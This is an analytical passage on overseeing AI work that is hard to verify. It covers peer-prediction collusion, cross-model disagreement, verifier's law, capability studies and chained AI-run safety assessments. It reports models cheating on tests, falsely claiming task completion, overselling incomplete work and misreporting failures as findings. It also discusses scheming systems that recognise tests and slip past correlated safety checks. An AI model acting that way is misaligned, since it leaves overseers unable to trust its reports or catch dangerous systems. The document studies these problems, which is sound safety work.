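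Judges can do better for themselves by agreeing on something irrelevant that varies. Suppose several judges rate reports as good or bad, and half of the reports are good. Two honest judges agree 80% of the time. Learning one judge's verdict then raises the probability of the other's from 50% to 80% in four cases out of five and lowers it to 20% in the fifth, so the average score is

0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.19.

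If the judges instead call a report good whenever it is longer than the median, they always agree and each scores ln(1/0.5) = 0.69, as long as the expert hasn't noticed the habit. The guarantee that Qiu and colleagues prove doesn't cover this, because it applies only when participants report their honest answer or some fixed distortion of it.

Participants can also win by coordinating their deception. In a test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones whenever at least half of the participants were deceptive. A much smaller expert resisted the deception better. Qiu and colleagues describe guarantees against collusion as an open problem. The problem is serious for an overseer whose participants are all copies of the same model.

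### Disagreement between models

Since agreement is such weak evidence, an overseer might look for disagreement instead. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have one model answer a question and use a second model to measure how surprising the answer is. Their main measure is the exponential of the negative average log-probability that the second model assigns to the answer's tokens. For a one-token answer, a probability of 1/2 gives a surprise of 2, and 1/100 gives 100.

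One test used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects. It took pairs of answers from one model, one wrong and one right, and measured how often the wrong answer was more surprising to a second model. The average was 73%, compared with 50% for guessing. Using the first model's own uncertainty gave only 59%, because a model can be confidently wrong. On MMLU, pairing two models of the same size from different developers worked as well as pairing a weak model with a strong one, presumably because the two had learned different mistakes.

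On trivia questions with supporting text, one pair of models with nearly equal accuracy scored 42%, worse than guessing. Gorbett and Jana attribute this to knowledge gaps that the two models shared. They tested only models of up to 8 billion parameters, so their figures may not hold for current systems. For questions of taste or ethics, surprise means something different, since two models can disagree about a wedding speech without either being wrong.

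### Complementary labels from narrow experts

Groups of people can answer some questions that no single person can. A cardiologist may not know what disease a patient has but can say that it isn't a heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) calls such a statement a complementary label and shows how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from many of them.

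Suppose each question has four options, and each option belongs to the field of a different expert. The overseer asks one expert, chosen at random, whether the answer lies in that expert's field. When the expert says no, the overseer checks whether the system chose the option that the expert ruled out. A system with the right answer never does. A system with a wrong answer does so one time in three, because the expert could equally well have ruled out any of the three wrong options. So if the system chooses the ruled-out option on 10% of questions, it must be wrong on about 30%. In general, for K options and a share q of questions where the system avoids the ruled-out option,

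accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2),

which here is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7.

An accuracy estimate from complementary labels is right on average but noisier than one from full answers. For a system that is 70% accurate on four-option questions, about 386 complementary labels are as informative as 100 full answers. On a set of medical exam questions, 300 complementary labels gave an average accuracy of 92.7% over three runs, the same as the full answer key. On MMLU-Pro, which has more options per question, the average was within a point of the full result, but single runs had a standard deviation of 12.5 points.

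Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama produced these labels from existing answer keys rather than by asking experts, so the results show that the arithmetic works but don't establish how often real specialists would be wrong about the limits of their own fields. The method also estimates only average accuracy, so a doctor can't use it to decide whether to accept the system's diagnosis of the next patient.

### Which questions each method helps with

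| Method | A fact that nobody can reach | Someone's preference | A question that may have no factual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubrics with model judges | Check whatever parts the rubric's author knows | Help if the person wrote or approved the rubric | Apply the author's view |
| Bayesian truth serum | Helps if some people know the answer and foresee others' mistakes | Gives people a reason to report their tastes honestly | Reveals what people sincerely think |
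| Peer prediction between models | Helps if most participants are honest and their errors differ | Little use unless tastes are related | Rewards views that predict other views |
| Disagreement between models | Flags likely errors that the models don't share | Little use, since tastes can differ | Can locate a disputed premise |
| Complementary labels | Help if each wrong option has an expert who can rule it out | Unnecessary if the person can answer | Undefined if no option is wrong |

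The methods help most with questions that no one person can answer but about which different people or models each hold some evidence. If no evidence about the unsigned poem survives, combining opinions can't supply it. For preferences, the main difficulty is getting people to report honestly, which is what Prelec designed his method to do. But the method can't show whether people will later be glad they got what they asked for.

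*Surprising Popularity*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, suggests that organisers could apply Prelec's idea to almost any topic, including the morality of abortion, because nobody has to learn the true answer afterwards. The method could help people state their moral views honestly. But treating the surprisingly popular view as correct also assumes that people who see the moral truth are better at predicting others' mistakes. Anyone can test that assumption for the forbidden fruit question by checking the Bible, but there is no comparable way to test it for moral questions.

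The method could also give opposite results in two countries. In one, 45% of people might call abortion permissible when the public predicted 40%, and in the other, 55% might do so when the public predicted 60%. The method would favour "permissible" in the first country and "impermissible" in the second. A moral realist would conclude that the method was wrong in at least one country, but would have no way to tell which. An anti-realist would say that it measured how well each public knows its own opinions.

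## How current models behave on work that is hard to check

It is hard to train a model on work that is hard to check, because developers need some way to score its answers. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes it more likely to repeat the attempts that scored well. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei drew a prediction from this, which he calls "verifier's law": the easier it is to check solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check.

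Wei lists five conditions that make a task easy to train on:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: a developer can check many solutions at the same time.
4. Low noise: the result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem from worst to best.

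Finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side 1 meets all five criteria. Google's AlphaEvolve system works on problems of this kind by guessing and checking. The 20-year research budget fails the criteria for speed, scale and noise. A task can become easier to check once someone has written an answer key or a thorough set of tests, because every later check then takes little work.

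If Wei's law is right, models should be strongest where checking is easy. One can also predict, though Wei doesn't, that models will mislead people more where checking is weak, because training then rewards work that passes the check whether or not it is good.

Wei's evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. But he says a benchmark that failed the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. Results on popular benchmarks are therefore little evidence of how well AI does work that is hard to check. Several groups tried to measure its performance on such work directly in 2026.

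### METR's tasks with and without a clear score

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year. The longest time horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

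METR also included tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Both results fit Wei's law. However, Kinniment and colleagues find that models are also getting better at hard-to-score tasks, so the difficulty of checking work may delay progress more than prevent it.

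Even the time horizons measured on checkable tasks are uncertain, because they depend on how long people take to do those tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons allowing for errors in the human times. An error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would multiply or divide a horizon by 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time is much more reliable, since it changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

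Models' time horizons also seem to be much shorter on ordinary work than on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the benchmark-based estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The difficulty of checking the work is probably only part of the reason, because work inside a company also depends on background knowledge that a benchmark either provides or doesn't require.

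### Epoch AI's test on its own work

The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. It grades the results against the standard it expects of employees, and a score of 100% would mean it could hand the task over to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models in the October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%.

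Those two models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so two models can be about equally good at work that is easy to score and still differ by 17 points on work that people must grade by hand. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best score also rose by 17 points in about three weeks, while OpenAI's did not rise.

In the October round, models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work. Hong and colleagues describe a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra tested other models. It limited their output so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Anyone who read only the report would have been misled about the models, and finding the mistake required checking the experiment's setup.

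In November, models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason for caution about replacing human graders with models. However, two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre, though they did not meet the standard for employees. Epoch had dropped a basic charting task from the October round because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, so the averages leave out some work that models can already do.

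### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) found that the best model is now better than experts at deciding which experiment to run next. Wei's law might lead one to expect models to be weak at this, since it is usually considered a matter of judgement. The test consists of eight open-ended AI research tasks. One model proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a second, the same in every run, writes the code and carries out the experiments. The first model can use up to 40 hours of computing on a single H100, a powerful AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, had at least two attempt each task under the same limits, and used the best attempt as the standard.

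The main measure is the compute multiplier. If an expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a result and a model needs 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then. The quality of their final results has doubled more slowly, every 14.6 months over the whole period.

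These results are weaker evidence against Wei's law than they seem, because Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks that are easy to verify. A program can score the finished work, typically in under ten minutes, even though nobody can tell in a few seconds whether an experiment was a wise choice. The model can use the score from each attempt to choose its next experiment.

To find out how much this feedback matters, the researchers made "messy" versions of four tasks. The model was told that its work would be scored but not how, and it never received a score. The table gives the compute multipliers on those four tasks.

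| Model | With scores | Without scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |

Both multipliers fell by half or slightly more, although with only four tasks either drop could be due to chance. The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because the experts had worked with scores. Both models lost a similar share, so the experiment gives no sign that progress is slower without scores. If the multiplier doubles every three months with or without scores, removing them sets a model back by only about three months.

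Models were worse than experts at telling real improvements from random variation. The strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to see whether it would get the same improvement again. This weakness in checking its own work would matter more on tasks where no program scores the final result.

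Models and experts didn't differ in originality. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 final submissions, and none contained a component new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either.

### Cheating and overstatement

Researchers can test whether a model admits that it can't finish a task by giving it an impossible one. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites the developers' own figures for impossible coding tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported in 29% of samples that it had completed the task.

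These rates measure different things, so they don't show which model is more honest. A model can cheat on a test and then admit it, or not cheat but falsely claim that it succeeded. Both rates also come from tasks that are unusually easy to check, because the researchers know in advance that any claim of success is false. The same behaviour could go unnoticed in a legal opinion or a research plan.

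False reports are a bigger risk to an overseer when the work is hard, even if the model behaves the same way. Suppose a model completes every possible task and falsely claims success on 29% of the impossible ones. About 1.5% of its success claims are false if 5% of its tasks are impossible, and about 22% are false if half are impossible.

Bowkis and colleagues say that models' cheating and overstatement appear to get worse on harder tasks, and they cite the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote in 2026 about models overselling incomplete work. Overselling is harder to catch than an outright lie, because a model can describe each part of a job accurately and still give the impression that the whole is finished. But harder tasks are not always harder to check, so to learn whether weak checking makes models mislead people more, researchers would have to give a model the same task with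 and without a check and compare its reports.

On TasteVal's tasks, which a program can score reliably, Jaffe and Sherburn found no cheating in the final submissions of four leading models. They attribute this partly to careful instructions and to tasks that left little room for cheating. A model audited the submissions and people reviewed only those it flagged, so any cheating it missed would not be counted. Still, the result suggests that cheating can be kept rare where researchers can define it exactly. By contrast, models trained on rubric scores learned to satisfy an incomplete rubric with worse answers.

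### Whether training on checkable tasks carries over

Developers don't need to check every kind of work if skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to other tasks. A student who learns to reason carefully in mathematics may reason better about law, and a model might too. Wei's law would then hold for training but be less useful for predicting what the trained model can do.

Some of the evidence supports this. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that developers may not yet be training models directly to choose experiments, in which case the rapid improvement is a by-product of other training. On their messy tasks, models that had no scores built their own sets of test questions in almost every run. Opus 4.5 mostly took these questions from its training data, and its results on them often predicted the real score poorly. Opus 5.0, the newer model, had a better idea of how to make a check. It often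 looked for public data that resembled what it guessed the hidden test would contain.

*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) suggests that how well models' skill carries over to hard-to-check work depends on the stage of the research. Hall and Myers compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. A trained reader can often point out the faults in a poor study design, but it may take years to learn whether a question was worth asking, if it ever becomes clear.

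Models also do poorly on other tests of choosing what to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how often models agreed with experienced researchers about which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error on the model's score is about 10 percentage points, so Fable 5 may have done little better than chance.

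*IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the researchers in broad direction but fell far behind in concrete approaches.

Progress may also have sped up less on work that is hard to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster improvement on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted these subjects, where a computer can easily verify answers, and according to the study, progress may not have sped up in the same way on other work.

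On balance, some skill seems to carry over from checkable tasks, but less to choosing a problem than to solving one. None of these comparisons isolates the cause, because each new model differs from the last in size, data and training methods, and developers also train models directly on hard-to-check work using rubrics and human ratings. A cleaner experiment would take two copies of one model, give only one of them extra training on checkable tasks, and compare their judgement.

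### Why carry-over is hard to measure

Even that experiment requires scoring the two copies' judgement. Bowkis and colleagues call a task a "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task" if it has no clear evaluation criteria and human judgement on it is systematically flawed. They point out that nobody can directly evaluate how well a model does such a task, so developers who rely on carry-over have to predict its performance. A model that learned to impress the graders could get the same score as one that learned the right skill.

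Researchers therefore use substitutes, which tend to favour cases that are easier to judge. Baig and colleagues had researchers discuss their disagreements before giving final scores, then kept only the judgements in which those researchers reported strong confidence. This made the test's answers more dependable but left out the proposals that experts found hardest to compare, where a developer would most like to know how a model does.

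A pilot test of design taste measured the wrong thing, and nobody could have told this from the original scores. Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, collected 250 pairs of items and asked three experts which item in each pair was better. The preferred item came first in 95.6% of the pairs, so a program that always chose the first item would score 95.6% without assessing either item. When they shuffled the order, all five models they tested still scored 100% in the craft categories because the pairs were too easy.

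*IdeaTaste* uses later publications as the standard, which avoids asking people for their opinion. But this measures whether a model predicts what researchers will do, and researchers sometimes follow fashions. A proposal better than anything published in 2026 would count as a miss.

Cost is a growing obstacle even where answers can be checked. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers 50 new tasks that each take a skilled person 32 hours. Having two people attempt each task would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not including the cost of writing the tasks. Tasks that need expert graders cost even more to use, because someone has to judge every attempt by every model.

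The messy tasks in TasteVal avoid some of these problems because the researchers hid the score from the model. They could see how the model behaved without a check and still measure how well it did. This works only for tasks that have a reliable score to hide. Where human opinion is the only standard, a model with better judgement than the experts would lose points whenever it correctly disagreed with them.

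## Safety assessments of new AI systems

Before a developer deploys a new AI system, somebody has to assess whether it is safe. That assessment is hard to verify for several reasons already described. Calling a system safe means claiming that it has no serious flaw, the assessment rests on human judgement, and proof that it was wrong may come only after deployment. Bowkis and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, argue that if AI agents do much of the research, the resulting assessment could be convincing but badly wrong, even if none of the agents is trying to deceive anyone.

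### A chain of assessments

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend. Under the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, developers start with Agent 0, which they have confirmed is not scheming, or covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. People and many copies of Agent 0 study its successor, Agent 1, and estimate the probability that it isn't scheming. The paper calls this estimate an overall safety assessment. If that probability is high enough, the developers deploy Agent 1, which helps to assess Agent 2, and so on up to systems far more capable than people.

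At first, people choose what to study and assemble the assessment. Later, the agents invent their own measures and write most of the assessment, while people review the results, much as a funding body reviews the results of its grants. Errors can build up over successive assessments. If each of ten assessments had an independent 2% chance of approving a scheming agent, the chance that at least one did so would be about 18%.

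Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with developers who fail to make the next agent safe but believe they have succeeded. They set aside cases where a scheming agent sabotages the research and cases where the researchers know they have failed.

### Crisp tasks, fuzzy tasks and proxies

A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear evaluation criteria, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, so reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, most people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't define a bus. The hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks defined earlier are the problem, because an agent trained on flawed human judgement learns the flaws.

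Tasks that are mostly easy to verify often include judgements that are hard to verify. An agent that tests another model for bad behaviour mostly writes and runs code. But it also decides which behaviours to look for, how to set up each scenario and what an odd transcript means, and these choices affect how useful the result is.

The hardest fuzzy task may be deciding what the results imply about safety. Researchers cannot responsibly test a possibly dangerous system by putting it where it could do serious harm, so they use proxies, such as honesty tests, probes that read a model's internal activity, and experiments on "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to misbehave. Someone then has to judge how much these results reveal about the new system. A high honesty score, for example, could mean that the system is honest or that it recognises honesty tests.

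### Five tests with one shared flaw

An assessment also has to combine many results, which can share errors, as the verdicts of a panel of model judges can. Suppose a developer runs five tests, each of which misses a dangerous system 20% of the time. If the tests are independent, the probability that all five miss it is 0.2⁵ = 0.00032.

Now suppose that one shared flaw defeats all five tests 5% of the time, perhaps because some dangerous systems can tell when they are being tested. Each test still misses 20% of dangerous systems overall, and the tests are otherwise independent. The probability that all five miss a dangerous system is then about 5%, over 150 times what it would be if the tests were fully independent. If a new system has a 10% chance of being dangerous before testing, and safe systems always pass, a system that passes all five tests has about a 1 in 180 chance of being dangerous.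 A developer who assumed full independence would estimate that chance at about 1 in 28,000.

| Tests | All miss, if independent | All miss, with the shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 0.00032 | 0.050 |
| Ten of the same kind | 0.0000001 | 0.050 |
| Five, plus one that the flaw doesn't affect | 0.000064 | 0.010 |

More tests with the same flaw barely help, but a single test of a different kind cuts the risk to a fifth.

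The developer can't detect the flaw by measuring each test separately, because each has a 20% miss rate whether or not the flaw exists. Running all five tests on the same dangerous systems would reveal it. With about 59 such systems, there is a 95% chance that at least one gets past every test. But the developer would have to build those systems, and the results would be informative only if the systems were dangerous in the same way the new system might be.

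Checking that each pair of safety tests is independent may not show how often all the tests fail together. Suppose two independent tests each miss half of all dangerous systems, and a third misses a dangerous system exactly when the first two both catch it or both miss it. Every pair of tests is independent, so a developer who checked only pairs would expect all three to miss 1/8 of dangerous systems, but they would actually miss 1/4.

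Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten research papers that each provide evidence that a new agent is not scheming. If all ten rely on the same theory of why agents behave as they do, and the theory is wrong, they may all be wrong. Their errors can also be correlated because the same model wrote the papers or because their reviewers share biases. These correlations can change suddenly. If a new agent learns to influence its own training, every paper that depends on this being impossible becomes unreliable at once.

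Financial models had a similar flaw before 2008. They estimated how often mortgages would default together using data from years when house prices had only risen, and they badly understated the losses when prices fell.

One remedy is to map the dependencies in a Bayesian network, a diagram of which uncertainties affect which others. This helps only with dependencies that somebody has thought of. A developer could instead have an agent pick a few key papers, which are easier to combine, but would then have to trust the agent's choice.

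### Why errors in AI research may be harder to spot

Human research also contains errors and shared assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect the errors in AI-produced research to be harder to find:

1. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones people miss.
2. Agents make mistakes that people wouldn't. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test what the test is for. A human researcher is unlikely to do this, so a reviewer may not look for it.
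3. Agents that share weights, data and training methods will tend to make the same mistakes.
4. Agents produce more research. Reviewers have less time for each paper, and the papers can depend on one another in more ways. Ten papers form 45 pairs, while a thousand form 499,500.
5. A correct method for making a very capable system safe might rely on arguments that no person can follow.

An example illustrates the first reason. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors, 50 obvious and 50 subtle, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. They catch 50 errors and miss 50. Suppose training then reduces each kind of error in proportion to how often reviewers catch it, leaving 5 obvious errors and 45 subtle ones. Reviewers now catch 9 and miss 41. To reviewers, errors appear to have fallen by 82%, but the number they miss has fallen by only 18%.

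The research in this example has improved, which is a fair point against the paper. Errors can become rarer while becoming harder to find. Bowkis and colleagues don't measure whether reviewed AI research contains more errors than reviewed human research, so the prediction they give five reasons for still needs testing. The danger in the example comes from developers treating the 82% as a measure of how much they can trust the agent.

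### Why trial and error is weaker here

Most sciences recover from bad judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether. An experiment by Albert Michelson and Edward Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. The mistake did little damage outside physics before then.

A mistaken safety assessment is more dangerous because it may lead developers to deploy a scheming system before anyone discovers the error, and the system might then prevent them from correcting it. Charlie Griffin, also of the UK AI Security Institute, describes this as a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026). For example, giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works but can kill them. Testing the drug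 in a dish is safe, but the result may not carry over to people.

Griffin thinks this trade-off is easier to manage in capabilities research, which tries to make AI systems more capable. A company can test a trading system with pretend money, then with a little real money, then with more. Each step tests the system more directly and is somewhat riskier, but the company can usually survive a failure. Alignment research may have no similar series of tests leading up to a system that could take control from people. If so, AI could speed up capabilities research much more than alignment research, even if the problems in both fields can be solved.

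Developers can learn safely from current systems because their failures are usually survivable. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike of Anthropic recalls that several models from early 2025 cheated on tests or deceived people, and that later models did so much less. It is unclear how far lessons from systems that people can still understand apply to systems that they can't.

If researchers can't rely on trial and error, agents have to do the fuzzy work well the first time. Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to train them to do this. One is to train on an easier task and hope the skill carries over. For instance, an agent that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests might become good at designing new ones. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent learns to predict inaccurate results.

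The other is to split a hard judgement into easier ones, as debate does. Some of these will still be fuzzy, such as how relevant an experiment on a model organism is to the new agent. Existing protocols also have no good way to recombine probabilistic answers that depend on one another. In the five-test example, a judge could assess every test correctly and still reach a conclusion 150 times too optimistic.

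### The case for automating the research

*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) argues that relying on people alone may be more dangerous than automating the research. Human researchers are slow and scarce, and they will probably run out of time if they do all the safety work while AI systems greatly speed up capabilities research. Carlsmith's goal is an AI system that safely does every part of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Such a system should be no harder to build than a safe superintelligence and would make the rest of the work much faster. People could continue to supervise and evaluate its research.

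Carlsmith also thinks that people can evaluate much of this research well. He distinguishes three kinds of work:

- work that aims to raise a number, such as a benchmark score
- normal science, where researchers test hypotheses by experiment or check mathematics
- conceptual research, such as philosophy and futurism, where people mostly have to think about whether an argument is right

A lot of alignment research is normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Carlsmith would automate that part first and use it to improve the methods for checking the conceptual part, for example by running many experiments on how AI systems generalise. Other industries also need to evaluate AI work, so they have a commercial reason to help develop ways of doing it. He concedes that their solutions may arrive too late and that mistakes in those industries may matter less than mistakes in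 alignment research. He considers failure plausible but still favours trying very hard to make automation work.

Leike told 80,000 Hours in 2023 that evaluation is easier than generation for many tasks, including alignment research. In a 2026 post, he adds that people don't have to align a superintelligence themselves if they have a system that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. Alignment researchers can understand such a system's work because it is in their own field. He argues that if people could eventually work out how to align a superintelligence, the system could too.

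According to Leike, measurement has also improved. Anthropic has one AI system try to provoke bad behaviour in another and a third judge the result. By this measure, which he calls very imperfect, Anthropic's models improved substantially over six months in 2025. Simple changes to the training data nearly eliminated one kind of harmful behaviour. Researchers also found and removed a dataset that made Claude Opus 4.5 more likely to notice that it was in a test. The model then noticed less often and behaved better. If it had been behaving well only for the tests, one would expect it to have behaved worse.

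Leike suggests letting agents that lack the judgement to choose good experiments try many, keep the interesting results and repeat those experiments many times. Repetition catches results that are due to chance, but not a flaw that every repetition shares, which is the case that worries Bowkis and colleagues. Leike reports little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although his team spent much of 2025 on them.

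### Results from automated researchers

Two experiments from 2026 show that agents can already do some alignment research very well. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents to find ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. A method's score is the share it closes of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct labels. If these are 60% and 80%, a method that reaches 70% scores 0.5. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

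The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding data. But when the researchers tried another of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. For example, they submitted both possible answers to a test question to see which one raised their score. Wen and colleagues say that understanding and checking the agents' ideas still takes far less time than coming up with them would, but they expect that agents will eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify.

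In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents work on ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, and also improved results on a benchmark the agents never saw. These methods beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven problems the researchers had made proposals for. The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts.

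The same paper includes a small version of the chain of assessments, in which Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released model. However, Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of automated audit that produced the 65% score, so a weakness in the audit would affect both the training and the result.

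Chen, Wen and Kirchner describe their experiments as complementary to the warning by Bowkis and colleagues, since they chose problems that benchmarks can measure and say their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. But one of their findings supports the warning, because 98% of the agents' methods on sycophancy used the same basic approach, and 95% did on power-seeking. Five agents may therefore provide much less independent evidence than five research groups would.

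### What evidence could settle

One reply to Bowkis and colleagues is that people will know AI research is unreliable and discount it. They might then give millions of AI-written papers only as much weight as thousands of human ones, so the main harm would be wasted effort. Such discounting seems likely to reduce false confidence, but discounting each result separately doesn't correct for a flaw the results share. In the five-test example, a cautious developer might assume that each test misses 40% of dangerous systems instead of 20%. Multiplying the five miss rates gives a risk of about 0.01, only a fifth of the true risk. The developer would have to assume a miss rate of 55% to get the right answer.

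Engineers who test physical systems such as vehicles measure how many of the relevant situations their tests have covered. AI developers could do the same for part of a safety assessment, but this would not solve the harder problem of a system that behaves differently because someone is measuring it.

Much of the dispute turns on evidence that researchers could gather now. Bowkis and colleagues propose several experiments:

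- Give non-experts a task that experts can grade, and find out which methods of supervision bring their judgements closest to the experts'.
- Have agents continue research projects that finished after their training data ends, then compare their conclusions with the known results.
- Test whether agents can predict correlated events, which requires combining evidence that isn't independent.
- Have one team use an agent to hide errors in a set of papers while another team, with its own agents, tries to find them.

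These experiments could show whether AI errors are harder to find than human ones and which kinds of review work best. But the last experiment, like any test with planted flaws, covers only errors that somebody knows how to make.

The deepest disagreement is about whether findings from today's models will apply to much more capable ones. Griffin says this depends partly on how gradually AI systems change from one generation to the next. Researchers can collect some evidence about that by training a model to predict a new system's failures from what was known about earlier systems, and checking its predictions on past generations, as Chen, Wen and Kirchner suggest. If such forecasts kept missing serious failures, developers would have a strong reason to slow down. Accurate forecasts would justify more confidence in the next small step, but they would have been checked only on systems whose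 failures people could recognise.

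## Whether the requisite variety objection regains its force

The objection from requisite variety was that an AI system can produce far more kinds of behaviour than an overseer has responses. The reply was that two responses, accept and refuse, are enough if the overseer can tell good actions from bad ones. For many of the tasks examined since then, the overseer can't tell them apart. A minister who can't tell a good 20-year research policy from a disastrous one can still accept or refuse, but doesn't know which to do.

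The objection can therefore return in a new form, which concerns information instead of responses:

1. To do better than a rule fixed in advance, an overseer needs information about which proposed actions are harmful.
2. For some tasks, no check that the overseer can afford provides this information.
3. For those tasks, the overseer can only follow a fixed rule, such as approving everything or refusing everything.
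4. No fixed rule gives an acceptable result.
5. Those tasks are the ones where oversight matters most.

If all five are true, oversight fails where people most need it. The third follows from the first two, so the argument depends only on the other four.

### How much control information can buy

*Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (Ashby, 1958) connects Ashby's law, published two years earlier, to a theorem in information theory by Claude Shannon that limits how much noise a correction channel can remove. Such a channel carries information about errors to a device that fixes them, so its capacity limits how many errors the device can fix.

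Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, prove a similar limit for controllers in general. They compare blind control, which acts without observing the system, with feedback control, which observes it first. A heater on a timer is blind, while a thermostat uses feedback. Their theorem is

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open^max + I(X;C)

X is the state of the system before the controller acts, and C is the state of the controller, which determines its action. ΔH_closed is the number of bits of uncertainty that feedback control removes. ΔH_open^max is the most that any single blind action could remove, whatever the starting uncertainty. I(X;C) is the mutual information, the number of bits the controller has learned about the system. So each bit the controller learns lets it remove at most one extra bit of uncertainty.

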